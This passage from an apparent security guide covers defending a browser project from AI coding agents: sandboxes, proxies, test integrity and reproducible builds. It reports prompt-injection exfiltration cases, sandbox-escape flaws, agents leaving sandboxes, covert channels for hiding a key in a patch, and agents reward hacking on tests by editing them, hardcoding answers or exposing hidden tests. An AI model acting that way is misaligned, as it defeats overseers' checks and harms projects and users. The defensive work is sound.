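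Codex has separate settings for allowing network access and for limiting it, and they are easy to misconfigure. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that if a user turns the network on but leaves the filtering proxy off, commands can connect to any site.

Code in the sandbox may also be able to reach sites that are not on the permitted list. By default, Claude Code's proxy checks the name of the site a program asks for but does not decrypt the traffic, and Anthropic acknowledges that code could use a permitted name to reach a different site. A project that needs a stricter limit can install its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, or allow no network access at all.

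The proxy can also keep credentials from the agent. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real token, and the proxy inserts the real one when a request goes to a permitted site. The agent can then use a package registry without seeing the token. This protects the token from theft but doesn't limit its permissions. If the token allows publishing, an agent under an attacker's influence could still publish through the proxy, so a release credential should not be available even in this form.

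OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs libraries in a set-up phase that has network access and any secrets the user has provided, then removes the secrets before the agent starts. The agent works offline unless the user changes that setting.

### A build script that runs later

Suppose a developer at the browser project asks a sandboxed agent to shorten the build of the image library. A prompt injection in one of the library's files causes the agent to add a step to the build script that looks for credentials and sends them to an outside server. The sandbox has no credentials or network access, so the step has no effect there and all the tests pass. The developer skims the change and submits it, and a reviewer approves it.

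That night the release job runs the new script. The project trusts this job, so the job has internet access and the token for the download server. The added step now works, and the attacker receives the token.

The sandbox worked as intended, and the agent never read a token or contacted the attacker. The release job did both, using permissions the project had deliberately given it. Any file that another program will run, such as a test, installation script or pipeline definition, can carry an attack out of the sandbox in this way. Cline's poisoned build cache passed from one job to another in the same way.

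The browser project could build without credentials and pass the finished program to a separate signing job, which would protect the token. A hermetic build, which has no network access, would also keep the script from sending anything out. But neither measure prevents the script from changing the browser, and the signing job would sign the altered version, so somebody still has to read the agent's changes to build scripts as carefully as they would read a stranger's.

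*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how a sandboxed agent can gain power indirectly through a pipeline, by writing a script and starting a workflow that runs it with broader permissions. Goel tested this with a simple agent built on GPT-5.1. In a scenario where pipeline scripts leak secrets, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs without defences. Ten runs of a purpose-built scenario are weak evidence of how often this happens in real projects, but they show the problem is easy to produce.

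It can also happen on the developer's own machine. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports seven findings by Pillar Security in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. The agents could write files in the project folder, and trusted programs outside the sandbox, such as an editor extension or a Git integration, would later act on them. Cursor and OpenAI released fixes. Google accepted its two Antigravity findings as valid but considered them hard to exploit and did not patch them. The attacks require a developer to trust a malicious repository, but people who review outside contributions routinely open unfamiliar code.

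### Permitted sites and readable secrets

Data can also leave while the agent is still running, through a connection that the rules allow. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to function, so its list of permitted sites included that address. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and an attacker's key for the same service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

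Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The company now thinks of each entry on the list as permission to use everything the site offers. By that standard, a project that allows GitHub so its agent can download source code also allows uploads to any GitHub account the agent has a token for, including one an attacker supplies.

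Anthropic showed the danger of letting a coding agent read secrets in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a prompt-injection filter had no outsider's text to catch. The attack would have failed if the sandbox had hidden the credentials or blocked the connection.

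A container does not protect credentials that are kept inside it with the agent. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a development container without its inner sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. OpenAI recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

An attack can also succeed before any limits apply. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, opening a stranger's repository to review a change automatically ran a command that the stranger had put in the settings file. Claude Code now waits for the user to decide whether to trust the folder before it reads or runs such settings. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes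 a related problem in Codex, in which opening a malicious folder could run an attacker's code because Codex did not properly check configuration settings. OpenAI has released a fix.

### Flaws in the sandbox itself

Sandboxes also have ordinary bugs. Codex's command-line program was supposed to limit writing to the folder where the user had started the session, but a bug could make it use a folder named by the model instead, even one elsewhere on the computer. The block on network access still worked. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected. Version 0.39.0 corrected how Codex determines the sandbox's boundary.

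CVE-2026-25725 was a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox. The sandbox protected the project's main settings file against changes only if the file existed when Claude Code started. If it was missing, code inside the sandbox could create it and add a command, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox at the next start. OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026) lists version 2.1.2 as the fix. To stop code from creating a missing file, the sandbox now puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs.

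Later in 2026, Anthropic fixed a flaw in how Claude Code handled Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. According to GitLab's advisory, an attacker could use misleading folder names and symbolic links (files that point to other files) to overwrite files in the user's home folder. These could include a start-up file that the user's shell runs outside the sandbox. The user first had to download a malicious repository and run Claude Code on it. The fix is in version 2.1.163.

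In all three cases, the agent's own software set the boundary in the wrong place, so nobody needed to defeat the kernel. This fits Anthropic's experience that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors held up well while its own proxy failed. A project is therefore safer with a plain virtual machine that has few shared folders than with a long list of exceptions, and it should install updates to the agent quickly.

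These flaws matter even without an attacker. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to help finish a task. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached real systems outside their test environments.

### Asking the user to approve each command

The older safeguard is to show the user each command and ask for permission. Claude Code started out this way, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. A count of the harmful commands they approved would be more informative. But Anthropic also observed that users paid less attention as the number of requests grew.

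Adding the operating-system sandbox reduced the number of approval requests by 84%. Developers might review the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't offer data on that. In its usage records, experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch the agent's overall direction instead of each step, so they have to notice when something goes wrong.

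Goel rates both approval and sandboxing as highly secure, but approval takes more time and gives the agent less independence. These ratings are qualitative and leave out an important difference. A person approves the text of a command, which may show only that the agent will run the build. If the build script contains a hidden step, the person has approved that too. The sandbox limits what that step can reach while it runs, even if the command looks harmless.

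Standing approval rules can weaken the sandbox. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. If a standing rule allows the command, the second attempt runs without prompting the user. Claude Code has a setting that prevents commands from being retried outside the sandbox, and a security-sensitive project should use it.

Companies now hand some approvals to other models. Codex can send requests to a reviewing agent, which refuses the most dangerous ones. Anthropic says that Claude Code's automatic mode catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so roughly one in six gets through. That miss rate may be acceptable in a virtual machine that holds only source code, but not on a laptop with a signing key.

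A person can judge whether a change makes sense, which a sandbox can't do. The sandbox lets an agent edit a build script in the working folder because editing files there is the agent's job. The most useful time for a person to check is when the finished change leaves the sandbox, because they can then read one patch instead of reviewing hundreds of commands.

### Why some information can always leak

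In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson showed why it is hard to guarantee that a program will leak nothing. He imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. An operating system can block the program from storing the data in a file or sending it in a message. But the program could also hide information in something it legitimately produces, such as the customer's bill. Or it could use something nobody intended for communication, which Lampson called a covert channel, such as making the computer alternately busy and idle while another program watches.

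Complete isolation would prevent leaks, but it would also make the program useless, because the program could not affect anything outside itself. Lampson's stricter proposal was to let the customer control everything an outsider could observe, which might mean slowing the program down or creating false activity. He recognised that this could be very inefficient and suggested that customers who could accept some leakage should instead limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

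A coding agent's patch can carry hidden information, just as the bill can. Suppose an agent has read a signing key and writes a patch for a public repository. If the agent can choose between *k* equally good options at each of *n* places in the patch, it can hide *n* × log₂ *k* bits there. With two options at each place, such as the order of two lines or which of two names to use, hiding a 256-bit key takes 256 choices. A large patch can easily contain that many without a reviewer noticing anything wrong.

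Leaking data through timing is slower but harder to block. If the agent can make a test job last any of 16 recognisable lengths of time, anyone who reads the public log learns log₂ 16 = 4 bits per run. Leaking the same key this way would take 64 runs.

An attacker would rarely use a hidden channel while there are easier ways to get data out of the sandbox, and a hidden message is useful only to someone who knows how to decode it. A signing key that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it through any channel, so the project doesn't need to find every hidden channel to protect its keys.

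An embargoed vulnerability is harder to protect, because an agent can't fix a flaw without knowing about it. Turning off network access for the agent's commands doesn't close its connection to the model provider. Even if the model runs on the project's own machine, the finished patch reveals the flaw to anyone who can read it, so the project has to keep the patch, the test logs and the timing of the jobs private until users have the update.

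## Can tests still be trusted when an AI tool writes or changes them?

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but it doesn't check whether the agent's code works. Projects mostly do that with tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with an expected answer. A passing test shows that the software gave the expected answer for one input, but whether that answer is right depends on where it came from. If somebody took it from the specification, which describes what the software must do, the test and the code are separate attempts to meet the same requirement, and a mistake in one usually makes the test fail. If somebody copied it from what the code already does, the test passes even when the code is wrong. Such a test can still catch later changes in the code's behavior, but not mistakes that were there when the answer was copied.

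AI tools can undermine this independence in two ways. An agent told to make the tests pass may change the tests or write code that works only for the cases they cover. A model that writes both the code and the tests may repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

### Agents that cheat on tests

Cheating is hard to count because a dishonest pass looks much like an honest one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this by making honest passes impossible. It took programming tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the written task, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the correct count was 2. The agents had instructions to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so every pass was a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short puzzles. It also had more tools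 in the real projects, so the size of the code may not fully explain the difference.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test's input, gave a different answer on the second call, or returned an object that compares as equal to anything. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating by editing tests, while OpenAI's models used a mix of methods.

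Agents cheat much less when the task is possible. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them edit the test files. On the 145 clear problems, Codex wrote the expected answers into its code once and Claude Code did so three times. Gemini CLI changed the test program once, though its solution was correct. On the other nine, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the task, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few to compare the agents, but the pattern fits the results of *ImpossibleBench*. A project can therefore reduce cheating by repairing wrong or unreliable tests before giving them to an agent.

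Newer models still cheat on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's evaluations, gives rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. Warning the models against cheating in the prompt lowered these rates to 37.5% and 20.0%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. But an agent can rewrite a test without leaving its own project folder, so Astra's result doesn't establish that it leaves tests alone.

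The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% range 13 to 11,400) when it left out the attempts that involved cheating. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR says that its conclusions did not change. A project that tries out an agent and records only whether the tests passed is in effect counting cheating as success.

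### Code that passes the visible tests and fails in use

An agent can also unintentionally write code that works only for the tests. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 systems, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

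The worst case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it wrote only looked up answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the program managing the attempts selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

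Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but they found few deliberate tricks. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts didn't share information about the tables. The difference is therefore a poor measure of dishonesty, though users would have the same broken database either way. When the agents saw more tests, the difference fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

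Another compiler in the study, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. It scored 83.3% on the hidden tests, and almost all its failures were invalid programs that it accepted instead of rejecting. The standard collection contained only valid programs, so neither Claude nor its supervisor got any warning. This kind of failure is particularly important for security-sensitive projects. Much of a browser's security, for example, consists of rejecting things like malformed images, false certificates and expired logins.

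### The same mistake in the code and the test

Our browser project also runs a service that synchronises bookmarks. After a user logs in, the service issues a token that expires at noon, and the specification requires the service to refuse it from noon onwards. A model writes the check as "accept if the current time is earlier than *or equal to* the expiry time", which wrongly accepts the token at exactly noon. The same model then writes three tests.

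| Time | Specification | Code | Answer required by the model's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59:59 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 12:00:00 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| 12:00:01 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All three tests pass. They run all of the code (100% coverage) and produce both possible outcomes. The model also tested the exact moment of expiry, which a reviewer would probably take as a sign of care.

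Mutation testing is a stricter way to check tests. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and runs the tests against each altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have "killed" the mutant. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, define this formally. Tests kill a mutant *m* of a program *p* if, for at least one test *t*,

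output(*m*, *t*) ≠ output(*p*, *t*).

This definition compares each mutant only with the existing program, not with the specification. For the token check, one obvious mutant changes "earlier than or equal to" to "earlier than". That mutant refuses the token at noon, so the second test fails and the tool records a kill. But the mutant is the correct program, so the tool has counted the repair as a planted fault and credited the tests with catching it. The tests also kill mutants that always accept, always refuse or reverse the comparison, so they can get a perfect score while requiring the program to make the mistake.

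A test written from the specification alone would require a refusal at 12:00:00. It would fail immediately, and the project would have to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

Mutation testing would have been more useful if the model had left out the noon test. The "earlier than" mutant would then have survived, and a person reviewing it would have had to decide what should happen at noon. Mutation testing is also good at exposing tests that run code without checking the result. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which language models plant privacy faults to guide the writing of new tests, but it also leaves unsolved how to find the right expected answers.

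### How often models repeat their own mistakes

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured what happens when a model sees faulty code before it writes tests. They collected wrong solutions from five models and removed those that were easiest to detect. Each model then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one containing only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

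Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. Both sets ran more than 95% of the code's lines, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't help much. Models that could see the code mostly followed it, even when they also had the description, which improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone.

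The same model wrote both sets of tests, so the comparison isolates the effect of seeing the code. It doesn't show how much more a different model or a person would find. Starting a new conversation is an easy improvement, but tests written that way still missed three quarters of these faults. Most of the models were small and inexpensive, and stronger ones might do better.

Hamidi and colleagues studied where detection fails, starting with 73,785 faulty programs. They removed 43,272 because almost any test would reveal their faults, which suggests that AI-written tests can catch many simple errors. For the hardest fault in each task, tests chosen for high coverage or a high mutation score made the program give a wrong answer in 32% to 39% of cases. But the tests nearly always accepted the wrong answer, as the noon test did, and reported only 1% to 2% of the faults.

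### What AI-written tests tend to leave out

Agents often write no tests. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, analysed 4,882 pull requests from agents and found test changes in only 49.6% of those that changed code under test. Agents may be no worse than people in this respect, since an earlier study discussed in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found tests in 42.9% of pull requests with agent involvement and 40.0% of those without.

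The evidence on test quality is mixed. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak explicit checks or none, though some of these changes may adjust tests whose checks are elsewhere in the file. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found more checks in AI-written tests than in human ones and similar gains in coverage, but did not measure how many faults the tests caught. The token example shows why neither the number of checks nor coverage is enough to judge a test's quality.

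AI-written tests often omit unusual inputs. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, studied 14,320 sets of Java tests from four models, including GPT-5.4. The sets that ran tested a missing value in 34.8% of the cases where it was relevant, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. They also rarely checked the code that handles errors. People also tend to test normal use, but attackers look for the inputs that such tests omit.

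Some tests don't run the real code. Programmers often replace a slow or distant component with a stand-in, called a mock. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found new mocks in 36% of test commits by agents and 26% of those by others. Mocking the clock is a sensible way to test the token at noon, but mocking the expiry check would make the test worthless. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports a related problem, in which models dealt with failing tests by adding classes meant to override the existing code.

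### Tests the agent cannot shape

Better instructions are the easiest defence to add and are worth writing, but a project can't rely on them. In *ImpossibleBench*, a prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests reduced cheating on one set of puzzles from 92% to 1%, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated on 33% with the same prompt. On the larger tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for a person reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

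The table compares four stronger measures.

| Measure | Effect on cheating | Would it find the token error? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected test files | Stops edits to tests, but not code that fits only them | No, if the protected tests contain the same mistake | A person has to approve real changes to tests |
| Hidden tests | Expose most code that fits only the visible tests | Yes, if someone wrote them from the specification | Writing the tests and keeping them secret |
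| Fuzzing | Finds crashes in code that passes the ordinary tests | Only if someone adds a rule about expiry | Computing time and sorting the results |
| Second implementation | Exposes stored answers when the inputs are new | Yes, if it handles noon correctly and the comparison includes noon | Building or adapting it, and explaining differences |

To protect its tests, the browser project can make the test folder read-only in the agent's sandbox and have the pipeline take the tests from the main branch instead of the agent's change. It should do the same for the program that runs the tests, the stored expected answers and any list of tests to skip. When the software's behaviour is meant to change, someone submits the new tests separately, and a person checks them against the specification. That person should also check the test data, since the XZ attacker hid malicious code there.

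In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. The bigger problem for an open-source project is that its tests are public, so an agent with network access could download them. The project would need some unpublished tests or new inputs for each run, and it would have to prevent submitted code from accessing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, revealed a task's hidden tests by hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to METR. Hidden tests can also miss shortcuts if they closely resemble the visible ones, as Gabor and colleagues found with three of Claude Code's partial solutions.

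Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or memory errors. It doesn't need an expected answer for each input, so there is none for a model to get wrong. It suits the browser's image library well because it can find malformed images that crash the program. But accepting a token at noon, when it expires, causes no crash. To find that error, someone would have to add the rule that the service never accepts a token at or after its expiry time, and make sure the fuzzer tries that exact time.

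A project can get the expected answers from a second implementation by giving both programs the same inputs and investigating every difference. Hamidi and colleagues used this method to identify the faulty programs in their study. It takes the least work when another program already exists, such as a different browser's image decoder or another library for the same kind of token. Some differences will be harmless, because a specification can allow several answers. If the same model writes both versions from the same unclear description, it may make the same mistake in both.

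Few volunteer projects can do all of this for every change. The browser project could start with the places where its software must refuse something. For each one, a maintainer who hasn't seen the agent's code would write down the input and the required answer, including the exact limit, such as noon for the token. An agent could then write the rest of the test, which creates the token and sets the clock.

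## Can a project prove that nothing interfered with a build?

Tests usually run before the release build, and users install what the release build produces. If somebody alters the program between the build and the signing job, the earlier tests won't catch the change and the signature will still be valid. A project can collect strong evidence that this did not happen by showing that the program came from a specific version of the source and a specific set of tools. It is much harder to show that the source and tools contained no malicious code.

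### Building from a closed list

A hermetic build can use only inputs that the project listed in advance. For the browser's image library, the list would name the source files, the compiler and every other library, each with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The build system checks every file against its hash and then runs the build in a sandbox with no network access. Any step that tries to download something or open an unlisted file will fail.

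A successful build shows that nothing outside the list supplied any part of the program, as long as the build system enforced its own limits. The build would reject a poisoned cache like Cline's because the planted files would have the wrong hashes. But if a listed library contains a backdoor, a hermetic build will include it every time.

Outsiders also have to take the project's word that the build used only the listed files. *Attestable Build Chain*, by Muto and Suzaki, proposes a system that records which files a build opens and produces tamper-evident evidence that others can check without repeating the build. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes verifiable builds, summarised the paper in June.

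### Repeating the build

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. A person or organisation that repeats builds on its own machines, called a rebuilder, compares the hash of its copy with that of the published file. If the hashes match, the published program is what those inputs produce, so any tampering confined to the original build machine did not change it.

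A mismatch is harder to interpret. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps and folder names as the most common causes, and adds that there might be backdoors among the rest. Vendrame (2025), who works on Tor Browser, had to prepare a second build of the first test version of Tor Browser 16 because the first had reproducibility problems on Android. The same batch of changes fixed a randomly chosen file path that ended up inside the program.

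A reproducible build protects users only if someone repeats it. SLSA therefore distinguishes "reproducible" builds from "verified reproducible" ones, which at least two independent build platforms have confirmed. Tor Browser's builds are reproducible, but the Tor Project issue *Document how to verify reproducibility of build of a mullvad/tor browser release* says that many users probably don't know this or how to check it. It suggests publishing the source version, the build command and the expected hashes with each release. Users would also need instructions for removing the signatures from the published files, because they can't recreate those signatures without the signing key.

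Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, has the most detailed public figures. Its newer service, reproduce.debian.net, rebuilds each package in the environment recorded for the original build and compares the result with the file that users download. In May 2026, Levsen reported matches for 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in forky, the next Debian release, and 95.6% in trixie, the current one. The figure was only 82.7% for trixie's security updates. That collection is small, with 15 failing source packages, but it contains the updates a cautious user would most want to check.

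An older service gives 95.4% for forky, but it measures something different. Reproducible Builds uses it to build packages under deliberately varied conditions and find out what makes them differ, so a failure there doesn't mean that the published file failed to match.

In May, Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from the next release. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

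Other collections are further behind. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the Python package registry. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), one automatic rebuilding tool produced an identical file in 15.4% of its rebuilds and another in 19.1%. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. With this program, the matches rose to 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds with equivalent source, but anyone who relies on these matches also has to trust the program's rules about which differences are harmless.

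Builds also become harder to reproduce as they age. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, an app store for open-source software, had already confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83%, and 94% of those matched the originals, so about 78% of all the versions were still reproducible. Most of the failed builds were missing a dependency. A project should therefore have its releases checked when they come out and keep copies of everything the build used.

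### Two rebuilders and one compiler image

A user's computer can check for confirmation before it installs anything. In a demonstration described by Reproducible Builds, a program called repro-threshold intercepts each Debian package and requests signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders. On the system in Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible, so under a strict rule like this the computer would have refused those 60 and anything that depended on them.

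Suppose an attacker has altered the browser's official build, and users' computers install it only if two rebuilders confirm it. Assume that each rebuilder has a 1% chance of being under the attacker's control. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both are is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

If the computer required only one confirmation instead of both, the attacker would need to control only one rebuilder, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

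Now suppose both rebuilders download the same compiler image, a ready-made package with the compiler and its libraries. If *s* is the chance that the attacker controls the image, and *r* is each rebuilder's chance of falling to the attacker in some other way, then

P(both) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*².

The table keeps each rebuilder's total risk at 1% and changes only how much of it comes from the image.

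| Part of the 1% risk that comes from the shared image | Chance that both rebuilders confirm the altered build |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 0.11% |
| Half | 0.50% |
| All | 1% |

The 1% figure is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Even when only a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance of a false confirmation is about eleven times higher than under independence. When all of the risk is shared, the second rebuilder adds no further assurance.

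SLSA warns that if rebuilders run the same pipeline software, an attacker could compromise all of them through one flaw. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian. Having several protects users against a dishonest operator, but the ones Levsen counted all run the same program, rebuilderd. The makers of DevGuard, a security tool, went further by building their releases on both GitHub's machines and separate GitLab machines hosted on a German government domain, then comparing the hashes.

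Rebuilders can't easily choose different compilers, though, because two compilers, or even two versions of one compiler, normally produce different bits from the same source. To get an exact match, everyone has to use the compiler from the original build, along with any backdoor in it.

### Signed statements about a build

Checking a provenance attestation takes much less work than rebuilding the program. When the build finishes, the build platform signs a statement that contains the program's hash, the source repository and version, and the workflow that ran. A user or package registry checks the signature, compares the hash with the file's own, and confirms that the repository and workflow are the expected ones. If these checks pass, the platform has attested that it built this file from this source. The reliability of that attestation depends on how well the platform protects its builds.

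The SLSA framework grades this protection. The table summarises the levels in SLSA's *Build*, part of the current version 1.2.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A statement of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the statement | Tampering after the build |
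| Build L3 | A hosted platform that also keeps runs from influencing each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

No current SLSA level requires hermetic or reproducible builds. An early draft required them at a fourth level, which may return in some form. A project can use verified reproducible builds to meet the existing requirements, but it doesn't have to.

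Each level also covers only a single build, so a browser built at L3 can contain a library built at L0. SLSA doesn't require every dependency to reach a level first because then nobody could reach it without starting at the bottom of the dependency chain.

### Short-lived identities and valid attestations on malicious packages

Trusted publishing replaces a stored token, like the one stolen from Cline, with a short-lived identity token. The project registers its repository and release workflow with the package registry once. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues the job a signed token that names the repository, workflow and branch. If GitHub's signature is valid and the token matches the registered details, the registry lets the job publish.

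While the job runs, however, any code inside it may be able to use the identity. On 11 May 2026, an attacker exploited this at TanStack, which makes popular JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how a pull request started a workflow through the pull_request_target trigger. That workflow ran the attacker's code, which planted files in the build cache. The release workflow later restored those files, and the planted code took the identity token from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious files across 42 packages.

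Each file had a valid attestation that correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a user who checked every detail would still have accepted the packages. Both release runs failed because a test step detected a problem, but the attacker had already published the packages by then. An alert for packages published during a failed run could have shortened the attack by hours.

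SLSA's maintainers say the attestations were only L2, the highest level that npm's built-in attestations reach, although some reports described them as L3. The maintainers also say that an L3 platform would have kept one run from poisoning another's cache. They have an obvious interest in saying that a higher level would have worked, but this claim follows from the L3 requirements. GitHub's own route to L3 requires a project to call a shared workflow instead of writing its own, and to trust whoever controls that workflow.

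L3 would not have prevented the next attack. On 1 June, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to push a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches in several repositories. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that npm accepted the resulting packages and that the protection on the main branch never applied. These packages also had valid attestations. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 malicious packages, with about 80,000 weekly downloads in total.

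At Red Hat, the platform correctly ran a workflow that nobody had reviewed, and no build interfered with another. A rule that releases must come from the main branch should have stopped these packages when the job tried to publish or when a user checked the attestation. SLSA version 1.2 also has a separate Source Track, which records how a change entered the repository and whether it met the project's review rules.

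These cases suggest that the browser project should let only a reviewed, protected branch obtain the publishing identity. The job that uses this identity should upload a finished file without running any of the project's code or restoring a cache. Like a separate signing job, these restrictions protect the credential but not the program itself.

### Why ordinary checks missed the XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins took about half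 a second longer than usual.

Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in compressed test files in the public repository. These didn't attract attention because a compression tool needs damaged and odd-looking files for its tests. The files did nothing by themselves. The altered build script that unpacked them was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that Linux distributions download and build. A reviewer who read the repository would not have seen that script.

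| Check | Would it have helped against the XZ backdoor? |
|---|---|
| The maintainer's signature on the archive | No, the attacker was a maintainer |
| Rebuilding from the same archive | No, the rebuilt library would contain the same backdoor |
| Comparing the archive with the repository | Yes, if somebody had examined the altered script |
| Having a hosted platform make the archive from the repository | Partly, the attacker would have had to put the script in the repository, where others could see it |
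| Building without the test files | Yes, the script would have had nothing to unpack |

Release archives of such projects normally contain generated files that are not in the repository, so comparing the two would have shown the altered script as one difference among many legitimate ones. To identify it, somebody would have had to regenerate those files or compare them with their original sources.

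Reproducible Builds (2025) announced that Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum had started orig-check, a service that tries to recreate the release archives Debian receives from other projects. For Python, Li, Jiang and colleagues built VCAligner, which matches a package's content to the exact version in the repository. Version labels were enough to find the right version for about 85% of the 2,984 packages they tested. For the rest, relying on labels would have left auditors with over 10.3 million changes to examine, and VCAligner reduced this to under 65,000.

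Building without the test files probably takes the least work of any measure in the table, and a hermetic build makes it easy to enforce because the project can leave test data off the list of inputs. Leaving them out would also keep test data added by an AI agent out of the release build. The tests can run in another job that has the files but doesn't produce the release.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

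All these checks depend on the compiler being trustworthy. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) why reading the compiler's source code doesn't justify trusting it.

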